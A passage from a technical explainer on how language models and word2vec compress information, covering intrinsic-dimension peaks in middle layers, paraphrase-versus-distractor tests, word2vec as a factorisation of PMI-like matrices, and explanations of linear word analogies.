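Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion for text in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They examined five language models, including Llama 3, Pythia and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They used 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection, and represented each passage by the vector of its last token. The intrinsic dimension of these vectors was in the tens. In four of the models, the peak in intrinsic dimension began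 at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to 23. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports low intrinsic dimensions for six smaller models, with peaks of about 19 to 22, or 1 to 3 per cent of the vectors' width.

Some increase in dimension is unavoidable with this method, because attention adds information about the other 19 tokens to the last token's vector. But when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in every layer, even though attention could still combine information from all 20 tokens. Untrained models had no peak either. The peak therefore depends on structure in the text that the model has learned to use.

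Pythia's training history also suggests that the entropy dip and the dimension peak have different causes. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the long first vector, the sinks and the dip appeared together by about step 1,000 of 143,000. The dimension peak, however, grew and sharpened over the course of training.

### What the last token encodes at the peak

Cheng and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes on each layer to find out what changes at the peak. Two tested for surface features (sentence length and the presence of a particular word), and their accuracy fell as the dimension rose. Three others tested whether two adjacent words in a sentence had been swapped, whether the sentence contained a word that made no sense there, and whether it described two events in a plausible order. These three reached or came close to their best accuracy within the peak. In OPT, both the peak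 and this high accuracy came in later layers.

This is a clear case of abstraction in the sense used for image networks. Whether a sentence makes sense does not depend on any particular word, and this property becomes readable as information about particular words becomes harder to read. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also reached their full accuracy at the peak. None of these accuracies fell much in later layers, so abstract information first becomes available at the peak and remains available afterwards. Information about individual words partly returned after the peak, which is consistent with the model preparing to output a word.

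A comparison between models suggests that the middle layers organise texts in similar ways. For each passage, Cheng and colleagues found its nearest neighbour in model A and looked up how close the same neighbour ranked in model B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B

With 10,000 passages, a random neighbour has an average rank of about 5,000, which gives a value of 1. A value of 0.1 means an average rank of 500. Within the peak, values between models were mostly below 0.1, although the models were trained separately. The same passages were not close to each other in the input layer. However, the models were probably trained on similar text, and some layers outside the peak also matched across models.

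Cheng and colleagues found that models with an earlier peak predicted the next token better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the model's average surprise was 0.65, across only 15 combinations of model and text collection. They suggest that a model that finishes analyzing the text sooner has more layers left to refine its prediction. Testing this would require changing a layer's dimension and measuring the effect, which they left for future work.

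They attribute the disagreement with Valeriani and colleagues partly to method. One group used the last token and trained probes, while the other averaged all tokens and looked at nearest neighbours. A trained probe can find a feature that has little effect on distances, but a nearest-neighbour test detects a feature only if it is one of the main differences between vectors. Meaning could therefore be present at the peak but determine which vectors are close together only once other variation shrinks. This would reconcile the two results, although the difference between text and other data may also matter.

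Researchers have also compared layers by how well they predict brain activity. They scan people reading or listening to a text, then train a linear model to predict the brain activity from a language model's activations for the same text. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, report that intermediate layers gave the best predictions and that a layer's accuracy closely followed its intrinsic dimension. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 such studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and also concluded that the evidence supports an advantage for intermediate layers.

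This is evidence that middle layers encode features useful well beyond the training task, but predictions of brain activity can be misleading. According to the review, when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A representation that varies in more ways gives the linear model more dimensions to fit the brain data with, whether or not it resembles anything in the brain. Layers with a high intrinsic dimension could predict brain activity well for the same reason.

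### Paraphrases and shared words

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether sentence embeddings reflect meaning or merely shared words. They used sets of three sentences, such as these:

- **Sentence:** "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- **Paraphrase:** "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- **Distractor:** "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

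The distractor changes one word and reverses the meaning, while the paraphrase changes most of the wording and keeps the meaning. A layer passes if the sentence a and paraphrase p are closer to each other than either is to the distractor d:

distance(a, p) < min{distance(a, d), distance(p, d)}

If the distances were random, a layer would pass one time in three. The researchers used 4,752 sets built from picture captions and about 125,000 built from simple factual statements, in which the distractor usually names a different person or place.

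They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without training to follow instructions, and two models that others had trained to produce embeddings, one based on Qwen3 and the other, KaLM, based on Gemma 3. For each layer, they tried both the average of all token vectors and the last token's vector, and the average mostly did better. The pass rate for averages often fell in the middle layers and then recovered, while the rate for last tokens stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and even these often failed on the captions.

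Instruction-tuned models did no better than the original models up to about the middle layers, then improved faster. The two embedding models were nearly perfect on the factual statements, where the distractor names a different person or thing. They still struggled with captions that differed only in an attribute or a relation, such as "inside" and "outside". Training for semantic similarity had therefore reduced the influence of shared words but did not eliminate it.

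Rizwan and colleagues tested whether the middle layers confuse paraphrases with distractors because they still encode the words too strongly. They used a linear probe to identify each input token from its vector. The probe was very accurate in the first layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before getting worse again near the end. The words were therefore hardest to identify in the same layers that most often failed to tell paraphrases from distractors. Shared words can still pull two sentences together in those layers, since a token can affect distances even when a linear probe has difficulty identifying it.

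The researchers also tested every layer on MTEB tasks. Scores for classification, duplicate recognition, retrieval and sentence similarity rose at first, fell in the middle and rose again. For the embedding models, these scores stayed flat or improved slowly in the middle and then rose steeply. Ranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores were noisy but generally improved. The best scores usually came from one of the last few layers, but not always the very last.

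Rizwan and colleagues place the valley at 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, where both word identity and meaning are hard to read. Prompt entropy reaches its lowest point and starts to rise again in the same region. This suggests that meaning is not easiest to read in the most compressed layers. Low entropy does not seem to cause the valley, because a similar one appeared in KaLM, a model with bidirectional attention whose entropy stayed roughly constant.

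The researchers also trained linear probes to identify the meanings of individual words from among 1,000 word senses. In Gemma 3, accuracy again fell in the middle layers and then partly recovered, but the later layers did not outperform the early ones. The best layer therefore depends on whether the task concerns a word or a whole sentence.

### Whether the studies conflict

The two studies of MTEB scores agree that the last layer is often not the best, but they disagree about the middle.

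| | Skean and colleagues | Rizwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and adapted versions of Llama 3 | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models |
| Sentence vector in MTEB tests | Not stated | Average of all tokens, or last token for embedding models |
| Tasks | 32, without retrieval | Fewer datasets, with retrieval |
| Best layers | Often near the middle | Usually among the last few |

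The choice of tasks probably explains only a little of the difference between the two studies. Of the older study's 32 tasks, 22 are of kinds that showed a valley in the newer study. The other 10 are clustering and ranking tasks, for which the newer study's scores were flat or rising. Including those 10 in the average could make a valley shallower, but it could not turn a valley into a peak.

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "the middle". Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the best layers between 25 and 75 per cent of the depth, which includes layers on both sides of the valley. A curve with a valley at 50 per cent could still peak at 35 or 70 per cent. But this does not explain the models whose best layers are among the last few.

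The difference in models is a more likely cause. The newer study used more recent models, and two of them had been trained to produce embeddings from their last layer, which should favour late layers. But the ordinary versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, which were not trained this way, also did best in late layers.

Averaging the token vectors may also contribute to the valley. If the average includes a first token whose vector is a hundred times longer than the others, that token dominates the average in the layers where its vector is that long. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found such vectors in earlier Llama and Gemma models. Repeating the tests without the first token would show how much this lowers the scores. Averaging could not explain the whole valley, because the probes for word identity and word senses used individual tokens and also did worst, or lost accuracy, in the middle layers.

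The results of Cheng and colleagues only partly conflict with a valley in the middle layers. They also found that information about particular words fades in the middle layers and partly returns later. But their probes for sentiment, toxicity and whether a sentence makes sense stayed accurate over the layers where Rizwan and colleagues found that classification got worse. Cheng and colleagues used last tokens and different models, so a direct comparison would require running both sets of tests on the same vectors.

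So far, the claim that the middle layers are the most meaningful holds for some models and tasks and fails for others. The link between meaning and compression is weaker. BERT's intermediate layers outperform its last layer without a dip in prompt entropy, and KaLM's representation of meaning gets worse and then recovers across its layers, also without a dip in entropy. A layer's prompt entropy is therefore a poor guide to how well it represents what a text means.

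## How word2vec compresses word co-occurrence

Word2vec is much simpler than the language models described so far, so researchers can work out more exactly what it compresses. It reduces a very large table of how often each word occurs near every other word to a vector of a few hundred numbers for each word. These vectors are too small to reproduce the whole table, so their contents depend on which parts of it training preserves.

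### True pairs and random pairs

Word2vec needs only text for training. The version called skip-gram with negative sampling goes through the text word by word and pairs each word with its neighbours inside a context window. With a window of two words on each side, "puppy" in "The smallest puppy of the litter" forms four pairs, with "the", "smallest", "of" and the second "the". The original program picks the window's length at random for each word, up to a maximum, so close neighbours form pairs more often than distant ones. Otherwise, word order within the window makes no difference.

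Every word has two vectors, w for when it is at the centre of the window and c for when it is a neighbour. After training, people usually keep w and ignore c.

The obvious training task is to predict a neighbour from the centre word. But turning scores into probabilities requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every step, and a vocabulary can have between 100,000 and 10 million words. Mikolov and colleagues replaced this task with a yes-or-no question, which is whether a given pair came from the text or from a random draw. For each true pair, the program draws k random words and pairs them with the same centre word. The model's estimate that a pair is true is

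σ(w·c) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·c))

which is the S-shaped curve of the 1986 networks, applied to a dot product. The loss for one true pair and its k random pairs is

loss = −ln σ(w·c) − Σₙ ln σ(−w·cₙ)

where c₁ to c_k are the context vectors of the random words. If a dot product is 0, the estimate is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If it is 2, the estimate is 0.88, and the pair adds only 0.13 if it is true but 2.13 if it is random.

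Gradient descent on this loss moves the vector w a small step towards c for each true pair and a small step away from cₙ for each random pair. The steps are larger when the model's estimate is more wrong. The vectors of two words that tend to have the same neighbours therefore move towards the same context vectors, even if the words never occur near each other.

Several practical choices reduce the influence of very common words. The program draws random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power ¾, so a word that is 10,000 times as frequent as another comes up only 1,000 times as often. It also skips many occurrences of common words in the text. If a word makes up a fraction f of the text, the program discards each occurrence with probability

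1 − √(t/f)

where t is typically about 0.00001. A word that makes up 5 per cent of the text then loses 98.6 per cent of its occurrences. In a test with five random pairs per true pair, this cut training time from 38 minutes to 14 and slightly improved the vectors' score on analogy questions, from 59 to 60 per cent.

That test used a billion words of news, a vocabulary of 692,000 words and vectors of 300 numbers. A table of all word pairs would have about 479 billion entries. The two tables of vectors together have about 415 million numbers, less than a thousandth as many.

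### What the dot products would be without a limit

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what word2vec would learn if its vectors had as many dimensions as necessary. The dot product for each word-context pair could then take any value without affecting the other pairs, so the best solution would minimise the loss for each pair separately. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that their proof assumes at least as many dimensions as words, although later work has relaxed this assumption.

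Suppose that one word accounts for 0.01 of all words and another for 0.02, and that 0.0006 of all true pairs consist of the first word with the second as its neighbour. In a million true pairs, this pair occurs 600 times. If the two words were independent, it would account for only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of the pairs, or 200 in a million. Random draws ignore which words occur together, so with one random pair for each true pair, this combination also comes up about 200 times as a random pair. (This assumes draws in proportion to frequency, without the power of ¾.)

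The model therefore receives the pair 800 times, and 600 of these come from the text. Its best estimate is 600/800 = 0.75. The S-shaped curve has this value when the dot product is ln 3 = 1.10, and 3 is also the ratio of 0.0006 to 0.0002. In general, the best dot product is

w·c = ln [P(w,c) / (P(w)P(c))] = PMI(w,c)

This is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would if they were independent. With k random pairs for each true pair, the best dot product is PMI − ln k, so the shift is the same for every pair. If k = 5 in the example, the pair comes up 1,000 times at random, the best estimate falls to 600/1,600 = 0.375, and the dot product becomes 1.10 − ln 5 = −0.51.

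Researchers had used PMI to measure associations between words since 1990, long before word2vec. The result connects word2vec to latent semantic analysis, which also compresses a table of counts. But it applies to a model with enough dimensions for every dot product to reach its ideal value, and nobody trains such a model. With 300 dimensions and hundreds of thousands of words, changing one dot product changes many others, so most of them must differ from their ideal values. The information in the vectors depends on which dot products differ and by how much.

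### Which pairs count most

Landgraf and Bellay (2017), in *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA*, rewrote the loss in a form that holds for any number of dimensions. Let n be the number of times a pair comes up in training, counting both true and random pairs, and let p be the proportion of these that are true. If x is the pair's dot product, the total loss is

Σ n [ln(1 + eˣ) − px]

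This loss is the one used in logistic principal component analysis (PCA), a version of PCA for yes-or-no data. Ordinary PCA approximates the data itself with a low-rank table. Here the low-rank table consists of dot products, and the S-shaped curve turns each one into an estimate of p. In the example, n is 800 and p is 0.75. A pair of rarer words with the same proportion but only eight appearances has a hundredth of the weight in the loss, so word2vec can be quite wrong about rare pairs as long as it is accurate about frequent ones.

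*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) similarly describes word2vec as an approximate weighted least-squares fit to the shifted PMI table. GloVe, another method for learning static word vectors, uses weighted least squares explicitly. As Lee (2015) explains in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, GloVe fits the logarithm of each word pair's co-occurrence count X with the dot product of the two words' vectors plus a constant for each word. The constants can absorb the words' overall frequencies, leaving the dot product to fit something close to PMI. GloVe weights each pair's squared error by (X/100)^0.75, up to a maximum of 1.

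GloVe gives a weight of zero to pairs that never occur together, so they have no influence. In word2vec, they can still be drawn as random pairs. Landgraf and Bellay consider this an advantage of word2vec's weighting. If two very common words occur together only once or never, this is unlikely to be chance, but for two rare words it easily could be.

Without weights, singular value decomposition (SVD) would give the closest low-rank table directly. Levy and Goldberg tried this, but the PMI of a pair that never occurs is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. They therefore used positive PMI, which replaces negative values with zero. One argument for this is that people easily think of positive associations, such as "Canada" and "snow", but find it much harder to think of negative ones.

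Their corpus was a 1.5-billion-word version of English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With one random pair per true pair, the full table of positive PMI came within 0.0001 per cent of the lowest possible loss. Compressing that table to 1,000 dimensions with SVD raised the loss to 24 per cent above the minimum, while word2vec's loss with 1,000 dimensions was 7 per cent above it. With 15 random pairs per true pair, the loss was 265 per cent above the minimum for SVD and 6 per cent above it for word2vec. Word2vec had therefore found a different compression from SVD on positive PMI.

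A lower loss did not always mean better vectors. On a set of grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", accuracy was 63 per cent for word2vec, 45 per cent for SVD and at most 47 per cent for the uncompressed table. SVD did slightly better than word2vec, however, at matching people's ratings of how similar two words are. Levy and Goldberg suspected that the weights explained word2vec's advantage on the analogies, because grammatical analogies depend on very common neighbours such as "the" and "will".

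### A loss that can be solved exactly

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) approximated word2vec's loss and solved the approximation exactly, rather than looking for an approximate solution to the original loss.

Their first step replaces each logarithm in the loss with a parabola that matches it near a dot product of zero. For a true pair,

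ln(1 + e^(−x)) ≈ ln 2 − x/2 + x²/8

For a random pair, the sign of x/2 changes. At x = 1 the two sides are 0.313 and 0.318, but at x = 4 they are 0.018 and 0.693, so the approximation is only good for fairly small dot products. After doubling everything and dropping the constant, the loss for words i and j with dot product x is

P_ij (x²/4 − x) + P_i P_j (x²/4 + x)

where P_i and P_j are the words' probabilities and P_ij is their joint probability. For the pair in the example, this is

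0.0006 (x²/4 − x) + 0.0002 (x²/4 + x) = 0.0002 (x − 1)² − 0.0002

The loss is lowest at x = 1, compared with 1.10 for the original loss. In general it is lowest when the dot product equals

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

The numerator is how far the pair deviates from independence, here 0.0004. The denominator is the average of the pair's actual probability and the probability expected under independence, also 0.0004, so the normalised value is 1.0. These values for all word pairs form the normalised co-occurrence matrix, M. With one random pair per true pair, M_ij also equals 4p − 2, where p is the proportion in Landgraf and Bellay's formula, so the approximation replaces the S-shaped curve with its tangent at zero.

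The matrix M agrees closely with PMI when two words are nearly independent, and differs from it when they are not:

| Actual frequency ÷ frequency if independent | PMI | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −1.96 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.96 |

This strongly affects a least-squares fit. If a low-rank table gives a pair a value of zero, the squared error is the square of the pair's true value. Under PMI, this error is about 21 for a pair that occurs at a hundredth of the expected rate and 1.2 for a pair that occurs at three times the expected rate. A compression of PMI therefore uses much of its capacity to represent pairs that occur less often than expected. With the normalised values, the errors are 3.8 and 1.0. Positive PMI avoids the problem by setting all negative values to zero, as if the words were independent,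 while M keeps the negative values but limits their influence on the fit.

The parabolas' unequal weights are still an obstacle. In the example, the factor in front of (x − 1)² is 0.0002, and it is larger for more frequent pairs. Finding the best low-rank table with arbitrary weights like these is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. Karkada and colleagues therefore divided each pair's contribution by P_ij + P_i P_j, which makes all pairs count equally. This change matters because Levy and Goldberg attributed word2vec's success to unequal weights. However, word2vec itself makes the weights less unequal by discarding many occurrences of common words. Karkada and colleagues also gave each word one vector instead of two.

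With these changes, the loss becomes

L = (g/4) Σ (w_i·w_j − M_ij)² + constant

where g is the weight that all pairs now share. Training must find vectors whose dot products are as close as possible to M. In other words, it must factorise M, splitting it approximately into a narrow table of word vectors multiplied by the same table turned on its side.

### The solution for four words

The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M. In this case, an eigenvector is a list with one number for each word. Multiplying it by M gives the same list multiplied by a constant λ, the eigenvalue. Here is an invented matrix for four words:

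| | piano | violin | tank | rifle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **piano** | 1.5 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| **violin** | 1 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| **tank** | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **rifle** | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ = 4, is (½, ½, −½, −½), which separates the music words from the war words. The second, (½, ½, ½, ½), has λ = 1 and the same entry for all four words. The other two, each with λ = 0.5, separate *piano* from *violin* and *tank* from *rifle*.

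A model with d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiplies each by √λ. With two dimensions, both instruments get the vector (1, 0.5) and both weapons get (−1, 0.5), so the vectors still distinguish instruments from weapons but no longer distinguish a piano from a violin. The dot product between an instrument and a weapon is exactly −0.75, as in the table. The dot product of an instrument with itself or with the other instrument is 1.25, halfway between the correct values of 1.5 and 1. No table of rank two has a smaller total squared error.

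The calculation is the same for a real corpus with thousands of words. The vectors that minimise the loss can be computed directly from the word counts, without any training. According to Karkada and colleagues, earlier work had established that word2vec approximates PMI with a low-rank table, but had not identified which one.

### Learning one direction at a time

Gradient descent finds these components in order of their eigenvalues. Let a be the squared size of a component in the word vectors, which starts at a small value s². As training continues, it grows according to

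da/dt = a(λ − a)

This is the S-shaped growth that Saxe and colleagues found in linear networks, and here it levels off at λ. A component reaches about half of its final size after a time of

t = (1/λ) ln(λ/s²)

If s² = 0.01, the contrast between music and war (λ = 4) is half grown at about time 1.50, the component that all four words share (λ = 1) at about 4.61, and the two finer contrasts (λ = 0.5) at about 7.82, provided that the model has enough dimensions for them. At time 1.50, the shared component has reached only 0.04 of its final size of 1.

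The loss falls in a series of steps, and with each step the word vectors spread into one more dimension, until they use all that are available. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as giving the model fewer dimensions. The model learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first. These account for the largest parts of M, so the first steps capture the patterns that explain most about which words occur together. When two eigenvalues are close, the corresponding steps overlap.

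The formula assumes that the vectors line up with the eigenvectors when training begins, but randomly initialized vectors do not. Karkada and colleagues argue that the formula still holds if the starting values are small enough, because the vectors line up with each eigenvector while they are still very short and then grow along it. Their derivation drops some small terms, and they leave a fully rigorous proof to later work.

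### The test on Wikipedia

To test whether the simplified model behaves like word2vec, Karkada and colleagues trained both on English Wikipedia. They removed articles with fewer than 500 words, which left about 2 billion words of text, and limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most frequent words. Each word had a vector of 200 numbers, so the table of vectors has 2 million entries, compared with 100 million in the matrix M.

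They also computed vectors directly from three matrices (M, positive PMI and PMI) by finding the closest low-rank factorisation of each. The analogy test uses the vectors to find the fourth word in questions such as "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?". The other two tests, MEN and WordSim353, measure the rank correlation between the dot products of pairs of word vectors and people's ratings of how similar the two words are.

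| Method | Analogies answered correctly | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Approximated loss | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Factorisation of M | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorisation of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorisation of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Factorising M almost matches word2vec on analogies, without a neural network or gradient descent. The factorisation took about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The result for PMI is the most surprising, since PMI is exactly what word2vec would learn with unlimited dimensions. Karkada and colleagues suggest that word2vec never gets close to that ideal solution, because its loss is nearly flat over a wide region and, with few dimensions, gradient descent stops far from the minimum in any realistic training time. Finding the ideal table first and then compressing it therefore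 gives different vectors from training with few dimensions.

The similarity ratings hardly distinguish word2vec from positive PMI, so they are weak evidence about which matrix word2vec compresses. The analogies and a comparison of the components are better evidence. Word2vec's components overlapped closely with those of the simplified model and less with those of positive PMI. The components also grew over time much as the theory predicts, even though the experiments used random batches of word pairs and larger starting values than the theory assumes.

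The test's vocabulary covers 87 per cent of the words in the text but only 53 per cent of the analogy questions, because the other questions contain less frequent words. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how well the simplified model handles rare words, which have the least reliable counts.

### Reading the components

Karkada and colleagues listed the words whose vectors point most nearly in the direction of each principal component. These are some of the words for word2vec:

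| Component | Nearest words | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank, robinson | Biography |
| 2 | government, council, national, established | Government |
| 3 | adjacent, located, built, surface | Geography |
| 100 | il, northern, di, worker, laid, oak | None apparent |

These topics are common on Wikipedia, which has many articles about people, institutions and places, so a different collection of texts would probably give different first components. Some later components are also easy to interpret, such as the eleventh, which concerns combat, and the twelfth, which concerns training and study. The simplified model's tenth and eleventh components are nearly the same as these two. By contrast, the first two components of positive PMI both consist of personal names, and its closest match to word2vec's component for training and study has words such as "piano" and "orchestra".

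Word2vec is trained without topic labels. Articles about government use many of the same words, so those words occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and one direction can account for many of these deviations. This is why broad topics have large eigenvalues. The hundredth component accounts for much less, and what remains may be a mixture of many weak patterns. The researchers named the topics by interpreting short word lists, but the components come from a formula, so anyone can compute them from the counts without first deciding what to look for.

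### Why single coordinates have no meaning

The first of the 200 numbers in each word's vector usually does not represent a topic, because the loss depends only on dot products, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. For example, rotating the four words' vectors by 45 degrees turns the piano's (1, 0.5) into (0.35, 1.06) and the tank's (−1, 0.5) into (−1.06, −0.35). Their dot product is still −0.75, but each coordinate now mixes the contrast between music and war with the component that all the words share.

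Since every rotation gives the same loss, the random starting values determine which one the model learns. Two training runs on the same text can produce completely different coordinates for the same word even when all the dot products are the same. The residual stream of a transformer has no preferred coordinates for a similar reason.

Principal components, computed here without subtracting the average vector, don't have this problem because they rotate with the vectors. A word's position along the first component, for example, is the same after any rotation. In the simplified model, these positions come directly from the eigenvectors of M, so they are properties of the text, apart from the arbitrary choice of which end of each component is positive.

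Even so, a component need not correspond to a concept. When two eigenvalues are equal, as they are for the two finer contrasts in the example, any mixture of the two components fits the data equally well. Principal components must also be perpendicular to one another, but the topics in a text need not be. The original word2vec has separate word and context vectors, which can be transformed in more ways than rotation without changing the loss. For example, doubling one coordinate in all the word vectors and halving it in all the context vectors leaves the dot products unchanged but can change the principal components of the word vectors, so the loss alone does not determine those components.

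### Where the solution applies

The exact solution applies to the simplified model, so its relevance to word2vec depends on how much the simplifications change. Karkada and colleagues tested two of them separately on another corpus, a 41-million-word mixture of American English and news. Replacing the logarithms with parabolas had almost no effect on how the components grew, except that the vectors stopped lengthening late in training. Giving all pairs equal weight had a larger effect, because it makes the components grow independently, whereas in ordinary word2vec they mix slightly during training.

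The solution also covers weights that are the product of one number for each word in the pair, but not arbitrary weights. It doesn't cover word2vec's practice of drawing random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power ¾, because this treats the two words in a pair differently.

A model that uses one vector per word cannot represent eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, because the dot product of a vector with itself can't be negative. More than half of the 10,000 eigenvalues of M for Wikipedia were negative. This makes no difference with 200 dimensions, since 4,795 eigenvalues are zero or positive, but it would prevent a very large model from reproducing M exactly.

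The experiments are small by current standards and do not include GloVe. But any training task that uses dot products to pull matching pairs together and push random pairs apart has a target matrix of this kind, so the method applies beyond word2vec. Karkada and colleagues derive the matrix for SimCLR, which trains image networks to recognise altered copies of the same picture. They expect SimCLR to learn in steps, as earlier experiments had found, but their derivation treats the network as approximately linear.

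A language model predicts the next word from many previous words, so word pairs are not enough to describe its task. The corresponding table would need an entry for every possible sequence of words up to the length of the model's context. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, three-word sequences would require a trillion entries, compared with 100 million for pairs. Karkada and colleagues do not have a solution for this case.

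## Why word analogies can be solved by adding vectors

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that word2vec's vectors can be used to solve analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". The four words form an approximate parallelogram, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". This structure emerges even though word2vec is trained only to distinguish true word pairs from random ones, not to relate four words as an analogy does.

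### Four words with two attributes

Suppose that each of these words has two yes-or-no attributes. The first, r, is 1 for royal words and −1 for the others. The second, g, is 1 for female words and −1 for male ones. Suppose also that the table that the model compresses has this entry for a word with attributes r and g and a word with attributes r′ and g′:

0.6 r r′ + 0.2 g g′

"King" and "queen" share the first attribute but not the second, so their entry is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The last column gives the vectors that result from the table.

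| | king | queen | man | woman | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | (0.775, −0.447) |
| **queen** | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 | (0.775, 0.447) |
| **man** | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | (−0.775, −0.447) |
| **woman** | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | (−0.775, 0.447) |

The eigenvector (½, ½, −½, −½) separates royal words from the others and has an eigenvalue of 2.4. The eigenvector (−½, ½, −½, ½) separates female words from male ones and has an eigenvalue of 0.8. The other two eigenvalues are zero. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the vectors in the table, and the analogy is exact:

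(0.775, −0.447) − (−0.775, −0.447) + (−0.775, 0.447) = (0.775, 0.447)

A model with one dimension keeps only the stronger distinction. "King" and "queen" both have the value 0.775, so the vectors no longer encode gender. Stopping training early would have a similar effect, as in the earlier example with instruments and weapons.

The arithmetic works here because each vector is the sum of a royalty part and a gender part. Explaining real analogies requires showing why real word counts would have this additive structure.

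### Matching ratios

Most explanations use an idea that Ethayarajh and colleagues trace to the designers of GloVe. For any nearby word c, the analogy suggests that

p(c|king) / p(c|queen) ≈ p(c|man) / p(c|woman)

For example, "his" might be four times as common near "king" as near "queen", and four times as common near "man" as near "woman". "Crown" might be equally common near "king" and "queen", and equally rare near "man" and "woman", so both ratios would be 1.

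The pointwise mutual information PMI(c, king) is the logarithm of p(c|king)/p(c), so subtracting PMI(c, queen) cancels p(c) and leaves the logarithm of p(c|king)/p(c|queen). If this ratio equals p(c|man)/p(c|woman) for every context word c, the words' row vectors in the full PMI table satisfy king − queen = man − woman exactly. But this does not explain why the ratios should match, or why the relation still holds when word2vec compresses rows with many thousands of entries into a few hundred numbers.

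### The random-walk model

Arora and colleagues (2016) proposed a model of text generation in which a "discourse vector" drifts slowly through the same space as the word vectors. At each step the model produces a word, favoring words whose vectors point in a similar direction to the discourse vector. Words with similar vectors therefore tend to occur together. If the word vectors are also spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two word vectors matches the PMI of the two words, and deviations from the ratio condition become small enough for the analogy to hold.

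The model's weak point is its assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, cites measurements by Mimno and Thompson in which word2vec's vectors point in roughly the same direction. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, add that an even spread would give the PMI table a set of identical eigenvalues, but its actual eigenvalues vary widely. The model also gives each word only one vector, so it cannot reproduce the negative eigenvalues of typical PMI tables.

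### Equal distances

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, make no assumption about how the vectors spread. They look for a property of word counts that determines the distance between two vectors, and call it co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + ln p(x, y)

This equals the logarithm of p(x|y) × p(y|x), so it is high when each word makes the other likely to appear nearby.

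Their derivation assumes that word2vec reproduces the shifted PMI table without error and that each word's context vector is its word vector multiplied by the same number λ. The squared distance between words x and y then satisfies

−λ‖x − y‖² = 2 PMI(x, y) − PMI(x, x) − PMI(y, y)

If every word also has the same probability ρ of appearing in its own context, the right-hand side simplifies to csPMI(x, y) − 2 ln ρ, so the distance depends only on csPMI.

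Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so the analogy can be exact only if "king" and "queen" have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman", and "king" and "man" have the same csPMI as "queen" and "woman". The theorem also requires the four points to lie in one plane, because in more than two dimensions a shape with equal opposite sides may not be a parallelogram. Ethayarajh and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient, although a crossed quadrilateral, which is not a parallelogram, can also meet them.

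The paper's evidence for the theorem's assumptions is moderate. In Wikipedia, among words that ever occur in their own context, the correlation between a word's frequency and how often it occurs in its own context is 0.825. In trained word2vec vectors, the correlation between csPMI and the negative squared distance is above 0.5. The theorem translates an analogy into a statement about word counts, but does not explain why "king" and "queen" should have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman".

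### Paraphrases

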